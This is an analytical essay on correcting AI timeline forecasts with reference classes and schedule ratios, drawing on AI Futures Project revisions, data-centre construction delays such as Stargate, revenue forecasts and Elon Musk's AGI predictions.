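| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
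| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat from 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, not their median, and that the newspapers had mistakenly compared it with newer medians. The forecasts did move later, by about three years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland.

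The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were based partly on new data about the length of tasks that models could complete and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one. By August his median for automated coding was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

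The biggest revision came in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that progress had reached 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

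As a result, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will reach the level in the table before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median date for that level was almost three years later.

### Stretching a forecast after a slow year

In early 2026, *AI 2027* seemed to be running late in the way railway projects do. Events were moving at about two thirds of the predicted speed and its authors kept postponing their dates, so multiplying every remaining interval by 1.5 would have seemed prudent. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar shift across the field. The first reasoning models convinced many people in early 2025 that AGI was close, but by the end of the year their forecasts were later than they had been before those models appeared.

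Stretching the whole timeline is a mistake if one year's pace isn't permanent. When a railway is built at two thirds of the planned speed in its first year, the cause is often lasting, such as bad ground or too few crews. AI's pace in 2025 was a weaker guide to 2026, partly because the models released in the meantime were helping with the research. The 0.65 was also a rough measurement. Using the average of the individual predictions in February would have given a starting figure of 0.75, which the authors reached in July.

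Lifland's earlier forecasts show the same danger over a longer period. In 2021 he put the median date for transformative AI at about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI were biased toward early dates. The megaproject evidence supports just this kind of correction for optimism. A year later he admitted that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two of the tests in the tournament, and moved his date to about 2050. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031. People drawn to AI may well have been biased, but he overcorrected for it.

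A long run of revisions in one direction is a warning sign that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly. If forecasters already use all the evidence they have, their next revision should be about as likely to go one way as the other, although a few large changes in one direction can balance many small ones in the other. Lifland's dates moved earlier at every recorded revision from 2021 to April 2025, later through most of the following year, and earlier again from April 2026. This record is too short to prove that he was adjusting too slowly each time, but it does suggest that the latest few months of news strongly influence his forecasts.

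The same caution applies to the November forecast. It came quickly, after one study of one company, and much of the evidence METR relied on is not public. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would be hardly any acceleration at all. Nor should a forecaster put all of a surprise down to the world. Suppose a model gives a large speed-up a 4 percent chance, and a study like METR's would report one 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After such a report, the chance that the speed-up is real is

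(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 percent

Those error rates are invented, and the authors had other reasons to think their model was wrong, including Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI now leads. Several simpler methods they tried also pointed to 2027 or 2028. Still, someone who added three years to their AGI timeline after a slow 2025 and subtracted three after a fast 2026 would have ended up roughly where they started.

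## Checking investors' forecasts of construction and revenue

An investor who pays for AI servers relies on two forecasts: when the data centres will open and how quickly customers will pay for the services they run. Megaproject records apply directly to the first, because a data centre is a construction project with a contractor, a power supply and an opening date. They are also a reason to doubt revenue forecasts, since railways have usually attracted far fewer passengers than their promoters forecast.

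The industry measures a data centre's size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, enough for roughly a million American homes.

### Late, cancelled and never started

The widely repeated claim that half of all AI data centres are late comes mostly from Sightline Climate, a research firm. In February 2026 it counted 140 large projects due to open worldwide that year, totalling 16 GW, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be delayed, as Latitude Media (2026) reported. Builders had started on only 5 GW. The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects had missed their dates. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reports that the energy firm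 Currence published the same range and gigawatt figures in July. Currence probably used the same data, so its report isn't independent support.

Satellite images led to a similar conclusion. In April the Financial Times reported that about 40 percent of American AI data center sites due in 2026 were at risk of delay, with major projects likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). The estimate came from SynMax, which looks for cleared land and foundations in the images and checks them against permits and company statements. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy replied that their sites were on schedule.

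The sources may disagree partly about what was due. Tom's Hardware says the whole project at a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026, and SynMax doubted that even one building would be ready by then. But according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer had promised only the first building for late 2026. Epoch AI expected the full campus to take until the end of 2028.

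*Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (SynMax, 2026) found several projects running ahead of public expectations, while about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027. SynMax was worried about those later projects because many of the projects due at the end of 2027 had not cleared their land by June 2026. Half of the projects originally due at the end of 2025 had cleared theirs by the same point, 18 months before the due date.

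SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts, rejects the claim that half the capacity is late. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote that their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. It moved by about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that developers lease out. They think Sightline missed much ordinary construction, since two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under way. Most of the supposedly late capacity belonged to early-stage projects that they had never expected to open in 2026.

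These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the firms use different baselines. Sightline compared projects with the dates developers announced, while SemiAnalysis had already replaced unrealistic dates with its own. Investors can therefore expect many announced dates to slip, but adding an uplift to a forecast like SemiAnalysis's would count the same delays twice.

Many announced projects never start. At the end of 2025, American developers had plans for data centres needing 241 GW, but only a third of these projects were under active development, an analyst told Fortune (2026) in March. The analyst expected many of the others never to be built. By June, developers had not begun construction on 526 of the 583 projects announced worldwide in 2025, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). Some of those were only months old, but 149 projects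 announced in 2023 had not started either. Announcing a project costs little, and in Texas companies had asked the grid operator for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand.

Cancellations are fewer but rising. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) quotes figures showing that local opposition stopped two American projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that it stopped 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments blocked 11 of the 16, and the developers withdrew the other five. But Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers often take a rejected project to a friendlier county, so a cancellation may only delay the computing capacity.

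Counts that combine late and cancelled projects are hard to use. In October, The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) cited an unnamed investigation's count of at least 47 major American projects delayed or cancelled that year. Fortune (2026) reported that another research firm, Data Center Watch, had already counted at least 75 for the first quarter. The October count must use a narrower definition. It also comes without a total number of projects, so an investor can't use it to calculate a probability of delay.

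Meanwhile, the industry is building more than ever, and it opened a record of nearly 6 GW in 2025. Even if half of Sightline's 16 GW were delayed past 2026, the remaining 8 GW would exceed that record by about a third. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) described construction as robust, although Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open in the next two years.

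To correct a schedule, we need to know how long delays last, but these estimates mostly give the share of projects that are late. A three-month delay would be 17 percent of an 18-month build or 25 percent of a 12-month one, which is close to the usual overrun for a road or railway. Some delays are much longer. In March 2025 the developer DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, promised the cloud company Nebius 50 megawatts in New Jersey by September. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the work took until January or February 2026, which gives a schedule ratio of 1.7 to 1.8. The ratio was high mainly because the promise was so ambitious. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that ten or eleven months is still very fast for the industry.

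### Stargate and the Michigan campus

Stargate is the largest test of these promises. In early 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a $500 billion plan to build about 10 GW of data centres for OpenAI. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was running, then corrected this to 0.3 GW six days later. The corrected figure was about 3 percent of the more than 9 GW planned at seven American sites by 2029.

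| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Projected completion, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown |
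| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |

The 3 percent delivered share is a poor measure of delay, because work on six of the seven sites had begun within the previous year. The share also falls whenever OpenAI promises more capacity, even if no building is late. In August OpenAI leased another 10 GW campus, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. On April's figures, that lease would cut the share to under 2 percent.

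It is fairer to compare each building with its own planned completion date. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project measured by the data firm Cleanview. Crusoe started the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026, but they were still not running in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. They had taken at least 15 months instead of the planned 12, a schedule ratio of at least 1.25.

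The New Mexico site is in much more trouble. The public schedule had it operating by the end of 2026, about a year after construction began. It depends on a new gas pipeline, which the state refused in March to let cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, which would more than triple the planned wait. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which is meant to protect a company when events beyond its control stop it from meeting a contract. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) still projected a large computing capacity there by the end of 2028, so specialists who follow the site disagree about its schedule.

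Prospects in Texas are better but uncertain. The Milam County site had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026) reports that the Shackelford County site received a permit for a 2.6 GW gas plant in November. Construction there was well under way. But the state's governor-elect had promised during the campaign to pause data-centre permits, and Texas has almost half the planned capacity in the table.

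OpenAI has also dropped some of its plans, including an expansion at Abilene. Microsoft then took over that expansion, so Stargate lost capacity that the AI industry as a whole kept. The change should count as a loss in forecasts of OpenAI's progress, but not in forecasts of when *any* company will reach AGI.

The campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is the best-known example of a cost increase. Tolomia (2026) reports in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* that the developer, Related Digital, estimated the cost at $7 billion in 2025, but the price was $16 billion, 2.3 times the estimate, when it announced the financing in April 2026. Rising prices explain little of this, since data-centre construction costs increase by about 6 percent a year, according to surveys.

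A comparison with other data centres would have raised doubts about the first estimate. It was $7 billion for 1.4 GW, or $5 billion per gigawatt, while an empty data centre with power and cooling typically costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. The new price of $16 billion is $11.4 billion per gigawatt, which is close to normal. The first estimate was either far too low or for a smaller project, and the developer didn't respond to questions about the difference. Flyvbjerg wouldn't count the increase as an overrun, because he measures from the final investment decision. If the financing marks that decision, he would measure any overrun from $16 billion.

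### Standard units or one-off projects

Projects built from repeated units, such as solar farms, usually keep close to their budgets. Data centres seem likely to do the same, because a campus consists of several similar buildings full of identical racks. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American developers increasingly install prefabricated sections to save skilled labour. A half-built dam produces nothing, but each data centre building can start earning before the next one is finished.

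The power supply is often built for a single project. Stargate's Abilene campus and an Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, started at about the same time. Amazon used the grid and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times Stargate's capacity, by Cleanview's estimate. At Abilene, Crusoe built its own gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Its chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the plant, about twice the usual figure for a building alone. Power and cooling faults also shut the Abilene site for days at a time during its first winter.

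Gas plants can also consist of standard units, such as the 620 engines covered by the Texas permit for Shackelford County. But New Mexico's hundreds of fuel cells would all depend on one pipeline, and repetition doesn't help with a single part that everything else needs. If the buildings, the electrical equipment and the power supply each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the site has only a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of opening on time. Getting transformers can take longer than constructing the building. In mid-2025 the average wait for a large one was 128 weeks, almost two and a half years.

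The developer's experience also matters. First-time developers account for almost half of the American data-centre pipeline, according to a Bloomberg column quoted in The Week. An investor would therefore do better to use separate reference classes. A cloud company adding another building on an existing grid connection resembles a standard-unit project. A new developer that depends on a private gas plant and an unbuilt pipeline is closer to an ordinary megaproject, and its forecasts should be corrected by at least as much.

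### How much late compute delays AGI

If data centres were finished late, AGI would be delayed by less time than they were, provided that research kept improving AI in the meantime. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fivefold a year, better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful each year, and AGI arrives when the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency reaches a fixed threshold. That product would grow 15-fold a year.

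If all the computing power arrives three months late, a laboratory always has what it should have had three months earlier. Three months of fivefold growth is a factor of 5^(1/4), or about 1.5, so the laboratory has two thirds of the planned amount. It can make up that factor of 1.5 through the combined growth of 15 times a year:

slip = delay × log 5 ÷ log 15 = 3 months × 0.59 ≈ 1.8 months

A one-year delay would set the threshold back by 7.1 months on the same assumptions. If only 40 percent of the computing power were always three months late, the threshold would slip by about 0.6 months.

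The growth rates are uncertain. Leading laboratories have been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, but the threefold rate for algorithms is an assumption. In Epoch AI's data, the record for data-centre computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Using 3.3 instead of five reduces the slip to 1.6 months.

It matters more whether better algorithms depend on computing power. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so late data centres could delay the algorithms too. If algorithms and computing power were equally late, the AGI date would slip by the full three months. But laboratories can protect a training run by taking capacity from other uses, which would make the slip smaller. If AGI needs an idea that more computing power can't supply, the date might not move at all.

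The calculation also assumes that growth returns to the old rate after the delay. A lasting slowdown would delay AGI much more. If AGI were three years away and growth in computing power fell from fivefold to threefold a year, the combined rate would fall from 15 to 9. Reaching the threshold would then take 3.7 years (log 15³ ÷ log 9), over eight months longer.

Epoch AI expects such a slowdown because bigger projects take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a data centre takes one or two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, so a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. But the waits can be much shorter than Epoch estimates. The largest sites have kept growing quickly so far, and Elon Musk's xAI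 built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

A late building hurts the investor more directly. In the earlier example, $100 million of servers with a five-year life would earn $10 million a year until AGI arrived and $40 million a year afterwards, so the investor broke even if AGI came by the end of April 2029. If the servers sit in boxes for the first three months, the investor loses $2.5 million of revenue and needs AGI by the end of March to break even. The same delay may also push AGI back by up to three months, which would make that earlier deadline harder to meet.

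### Revenue against forecast

A *benefit shortfall* is the percentage by which a project's actual benefits fall below the forecast. A product expected to sell $40 million a year that sells $30 million has a shortfall of 25 percent. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, found that, on average, 25 rail projects carried 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, while traffic on 183 road projects was about 10 percent higher than forecast. A railway that costs 40 percent more than planned and carries half the expected passengers costs almost three times as much per passenger as planned.

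AI revenue has so far beaten the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had passed $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too low, giving the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

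This doesn't make AI companies better forecasters than railway promoters, because the superforecasters had nothing to sell, while the promoters wanted their railways built. A fair comparison would use the revenue projections AI companies gave investors when they raised the money. A railway also can't sell tickets until its line opens, but an AI company can keep selling from its existing data centres while it builds more.

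Past growth may not last either. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating"). Revenue can still rise quickly at a steady growth rate, but investors who expected growth to speed up would be disappointed. Todd had forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks this may be too high.

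The data centres under construction need much more revenue than today's. SynMax assumes that a large cloud company earns $3.5 million per megawatt each quarter. At that rate, Stargate's 9 GW would have to bring in about $126 billion a year, more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales in July. This figure is rough because rental prices change and companies count megawatts in different ways. Even so, beating the 2026 forecast doesn't show that Stargate will pay for itself.

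### Debt and slow adoption

Borrowing makes a delay more expensive. Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds to help pay for the $16 billion Michigan campus. At an illustrative interest rate of 7 percent, each three-month delay would cost $245 million in interest before the site earned anything. Other lenders face similar risks. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (Reuters, November 2026). Some of that debt is riskier than the rest, since Microsoft can pay its lenders from its other businesses, while bonds for one campus may depend on a single tenant's rent.

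Construction delays also leave expensive chips idle, but the direct losses look modest. SynMax estimates them at just over $3 billion by the end of 2027 for the public companies it tracks, compared with the more than $3 trillion that companies and investors are committing to data centres worldwide.

Weak demand would be a much bigger problem. Suppose AGI raises the servers' earnings in the example to $20 million a year instead of $40 million, a shortfall about as large as the railways'. The investor would then break even only if AGI arrived on the first day.

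Businesses may well adopt AI slowly, as factories did with electricity, because they have to reorganise their work around it. In Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), Guy Wolf of the financial firm Marex warned that slower business adoption could leave data centres underused or worthless. At the end of 2025, the data centre vacancy rate in the main North American markets was a record low of 1.4 percent, even though capacity had grown by 36 percent. But the vacancy rate measures only whether space is leased, and AI companies lease much of it in the hope of customers they don't yet have.

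Slow adoption could delay AGI by making investors less willing to pay for the next generation of data centres, though it wouldn't stop a laboratory from building AGI with computers it already had. Less investment would cause a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power, which can delay AGI by many months, whereas a three-month construction delay sets it back by about two.

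## Calculating an adjusted date

Adjusting a promised date takes one multiplication and one addition:

adjusted date = statement date + promised duration × schedule ratio

The forecaster takes the ratio from a reference class by choosing a percentile. For the nuclear projects in the Swiss Energy Foundation's study, the 50th percentile of the schedule ratio is 1.40 and the 80th is 2.04. If a new project resembles the old ones, multiplying its planned duration by 1.40 gives a date it has an even chance of meeting, and using 2.04 raises that chance to 80 percent.

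### Musk's promise for the end of 2027

On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk predicted on X that AI would reach "a superhuman level" at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) considers this essentially the same as Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human, with the date moved from 2025 to 2027.

The new claim sets a higher standard than AGI for digital work but leaves out physical work. News reports have softened it. The Free Press Journal described it as AI matching or exceeding people in *nearly* every category of digital work, which is much easier than being superhuman at all of it. The adjustment has to apply to Musk's original wording.

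The promised duration is 16 months. Todd's rule of thumb for AI company leaders corresponds to ratios between 1 and 3, so the adjusted date falls between the end of December 2027 (16 × 1) and the end of August 2030 (16 × 3). A ratio of 2 gives the end of April 2029. If the delay is instead at most 12 months, as it was for the six-month promises behind Todd's rule, the latest date is the end of 2028.

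Small changes in a promise can matter more than the choice of ratio. Three weeks later, Musk wrote that AI would outdo people in every field by the end of 2027, or "maybe 2028, at the latest" (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). "At the latest" describes a worst case, which already contains some slack, so it would be a mistake to triple the roughly 27 months to the end of 2028, which would give the middle of 2033. The slack may not be enough, though, since more than half of the thesis students missed even their worst-case dates.

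A forecaster could also extrapolate from Musk's own revisions. In April 2024 his date was about 21 months away, and 29 months later it was 16 months away, only five months closer. At that rate it would take almost eight more years to arrive, which means 2034. However, two statements with different wording are weak evidence of a trend, and over a longer period his date has moved earlier. According to Mehta, Musk said in 2017 that AI would outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040.

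### How far the class moves the date

The table applies the same formula to Musk's 16 months with schedule ratios for construction, research programmes and self-driving cars.

| Reference class | Ratio at 50% | Date at 50% | Ratio at 80% | Date at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong roads, from the first estimate | 1.26 | May 2028 | 1.75 | End of December 2028 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 1.27 | May 2028 | Not reported | – |
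| Nuclear projects | 1.40 | July 2028 | 2.04 | May 2029 |
| Five famous research programmes | 1.65 | November 2028 | Too few cases | – |
| Four self-driving promises | At least 3.1 | October 2030 or later | Too few cases | – |

The three construction classes give even-odds dates within about two months of each other, so the choice among them matters little. Using self-driving cars instead moves the date by almost two and a half years, but that class is based on only four promises.

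The extremes differ much more than the medians. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 6 percent of dams took at least 2.27 times as long as planned, which would move Musk's date to September 2029 or later. The slowest dam took about five times as long as planned, equivalent to May 2033, and the fastest took 71 percent of the planned time, equivalent to August 2027.

The construction ratios are probably too high for this claim, because any laboratory could make it come true, not only Musk's.

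### Turning a pace into a ratio

A measured pace, like the one for the *AI 2027* scenario, is the inverse of a schedule ratio. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, each predicted month takes 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33 months, so a predicted 24 months would take 32.

In the scenario, companies automate coding 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75 percent of that pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60 percent it would take 35 months, until March 2028. Lifland and colleagues reached the same results, which they stated as "mid-2027" and "early 2028".

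An error in the estimated pace moves the date more if the true pace is slower than if it is faster by the same amount. A pace of 60 percent instead of 75 adds seven months, while a pace of 90 percent removes fewer than five. For the same reason, a forecaster considering several possible paces should convert each one to a date and then average the dates. If the pace is equally likely to be 50 or 100 percent, a 24-month plan will take either 48 or 24 months, an average of 36. Converting the average pace of 75 percent gives only 32.

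The conversion also assumes that the pace will last. Suppose a team has taken 16 months to finish the first 12 months of work in a two-year plan. If the team continues at 75 percent of the planned pace, the second half will take another 16 months, for a total of 32. If it returns to the planned pace, the second half will take 12 months, for a total of 28.

The pace of AI did change. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February 2026 estimate gave a ratio of 1.54. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI had taken about 19 months to reach a level of acceleration that the scenario reached in 24, so the ratio for that measure was 0.79.

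### Mixing two classes

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes can give each a weight and combine them. The right thing to combine is the *chance* that the event has happened by each date:

chance by a date = weight of A × chance in A + weight of B × chance in B

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that Musk's claim is like a nuclear project, where engineers know what they have to build, and a 30 percent chance that it needs a discovery. The figures below for the second class are invented, because nobody has a good dataset of promises that depend on a discovery.

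| Ratio | Date for Musk's claim | Nuclear projects | Needs a discovery | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | End of December 2027 | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| 1.40 | July 2028 | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| 2.04 | May 2029 | 80% | 35% | 67% |
| 2.63 | March 2030 | 95% | 45% | 80% |

The 7 percent comes from Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who found that 93 percent of 191 nuclear projects were late. The other nuclear figures come from the Swiss study. For the last row, the calculation is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80.

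Adding the second class moves the 80 percent date from May 2029 to March 2030, a delay of almost ten months. The 50 percent date moves much less, from July 2028 to about the end of October 2028, assuming the chance rises steadily between the rows.

Averaging the two classes' median dates would give the wrong median for the mix. If the discovery class has a median ratio of 3.5, the weighted average of the medians is 0.7 × 1.40 + 0.3 × 3.5, or 2.03, which corresponds to May 2029. The mix gives about a 66 percent chance of success by then, while a median date should give 50 percent. If a fifth of the projects in the discovery class never succeed, the mix includes a 6 percent chance of never succeeding, so it has no 95th percentile date.

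Lifland and colleagues combined three ways of predicting when AI will automate coding, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The weight given to each is a matter of judgement, and each author chose their own weights. Kokotajlo then moved the model's date one month earlier because the scenario's 75 percent pace implied a slightly earlier date.

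Kokotajlo was struck by how similar the dates from all the methods were and became somewhat more confident. Some extra confidence is reasonable, but the three methods feed into one model and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to each. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing beliefs. It would be much better evidence if three outsiders with separate models reached the same date.

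### Updating a claim that is already late

The weights should change if a deadline is missed. If the AI that Musk promised has not arrived by May 2029, 80 percent of the outcomes in the nuclear class will have been ruled out, but only 35 percent of those in the discovery class. Multiplying each class's weight by the percentage of its outcomes that remain gives 0.7 × 20 = 14 for the nuclear class and 0.3 × 65 = 19.5 for the discovery class. The weight on the nuclear class therefore falls from 70 percent to 42 percent (14 ÷ (14 + 19.5)).

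The same reasoning works within a single class. The forecaster discards every outcome that would already have happened and rescales the rest:

chance of taking longer than t, once s months have passed = chance of taking longer than t ÷ chance of taking longer than s

Half of the nuclear projects took more than 1.40 times as long as planned, and a fifth took more than 2.04 times as long. A project still unfinished at 1.40 times its planned duration therefore has a 40 percent chance (20 ÷ 50) of taking more than 2.04 times as long as planned, up from 20 percent at the start.

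If the late cases follow a Pareto curve, where a smaller α means more extreme delays, the formula becomes (s ÷ t)^α. Setting that to one half gives the new median:

new median = s × 2^(1/α)

If a promise of 20 months is still unmet after 30, the new median depends on α. With an α of 1, the median is 60 months from the statement, so the median remaining wait is 30 months. With an α of 2, the median is about 42 months, which leaves about 12. The schedule records of IT projects gave an α of 2.3, which implies a median of 41 months.

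Once a promise is far enough into the tail, the time already taken predicts the remaining wait, and the 20 months originally promised no longer affects the estimate. The predicted wait grows with the delay. With an α of 1, the median remaining wait equals the time already taken, so a promise still unmet after 60 months would have a median total time of 120 months.

Musk's older claim resembles this example. When Fortune (2024) reported it, the deadline was about 21 months away. By 5 December 2026, 32 months had passed since that report. Assuming no AI yet meets the description, an α of 2 gives a new median of 45 months after the report, or January 2028, and an α of 1 gives 64 months, or August 2029. The earlier date is almost the same as the one Musk now gives for something similar.

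A forecaster who treats the August 2026 post as a new claim and forgets the old one loses the evidence of the delay. The old claim should stay in the record as unresolved.

These medians may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the Pareto curve describes only the tail, and a promise that has taken 1.5 times as long as planned may not have reached it. The IT researchers fitted their cost curve only to projects that had at least doubled their budgets. Second, the formula uses only the delay. A bridge that is a year late but needs only its last span won't take as long again, and AI improved a great deal during Musk's 32 months. When it's possible to see how much work is left, that is better evidence than the curve.

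### Errors that move the date

The easiest mistake is to use a study's figure for cost overruns instead of its figure for delays. The 80th percentile of cost overruns for nuclear projects is 202 percent. Applying that to Musk's 16 months gives September 2030 instead of May 2029, a difference of 16 months.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider a mismatched baseline the most common error in reference class forecasts. Planners often apply overruns measured from contract signing to a project still years from signing, which makes the correction too small. Hong Kong's road projects were 18 percent late on average when measured from the last official estimate, but 58 percent late when measured from the first. Applied to Musk's claim, the smaller figure gives March 2028 and the larger gives October 2028.

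The overrun ratio applies to the time between the date of the estimate and the predicted date, because the records measure delay from the date of the estimate. A 20 percent overrun therefore adds about three months to Musk's promise. It would be a mistake to count from the start of AI research in 1956, which would make the period to 2027 71 years long and the overrun 14 years. A forecaster should also apply the ratio only once, from the statement date. If the forecaster kept reapplying it to the time left, the correction would shrink as the deadline approached and vanish on the last day, when the risk of lateness is clearest. Any later change should come from discarding outcomes that have been ruled out.

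Many published forecasts already include an outside view or some other allowance for delay. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues explained that Lifland had made his forecast later than the model's to allow for the model's unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. His median for the automation of coding was January 2030, about 41 months away. Multiplying those 41 months by 1.40 would add another 16, largely for reasons he had already counted. Delays to data centres could also be counted twice. A three-month construction delay might set AGI back by about two months, but past projects also waited for late equipment, so their schedule ratios already include such delays.

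British Treasury guidance deals with this overlap by reducing the general uplift as planners add specific risks to their estimates. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the uplift never falls to zero, because every plan leaves out risks nobody has thought of.

The planning fallacy concerns people's own projects, so forecasters who aren't building anything need a different correction, or none. A 40 percent uplift would have moved AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics from about 2054 to 2065, but AI solved one in 2026.

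People who admit they are uncertain often widen only the late side of a forecast, though one in five dams wasn't late. Flyvbjerg recommends widening the range toward that of the reference class, which includes projects that finished early.

In the August update, for example, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote it, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70 percent chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 percent, which moved probability to later dates, although he had also listed reasons for faster progress, including higher spending by AI companies than the model assumed. In the same update, Lifland recalled that he had once put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when an older model gave December 2028, and said his own date now looked more accurate. Three months later, both men expected a superhuman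 AI researcher, which is harder to build than a superhuman coder, in 2027. If they are right, the older model's date was too late and Lifland's adjustment made the forecast worse.

### Choosing a percentile

The best percentile depends on what it costs to be wrong in each direction. Suppose somebody has to pick one date to plan for. Moving that date a month later helps if the event turns out to be late and hurts if it turns out to be early. The two effects balance at

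percentile = cost of late arrival ÷ (cost of late arrival + cost of early arrival)

where each cost is for one month's difference from the planned date.

An investor who has borrowed to buy servers might lose $4 million in interest and missed revenue if AGI arrives a month later than planned, and $1 million if it arrives a month earlier, from having kept too much money in reserve. The formula gives 4 ÷ 5, so the investor should plan for the 80th percentile. For a safety planner, a month in which dangerous AI exists before the safeguards are ready might do four times as much harm as a month in which finished safeguards sit unused. The formula then gives 1 ÷ 5, so the planner should use the 20th percentile.

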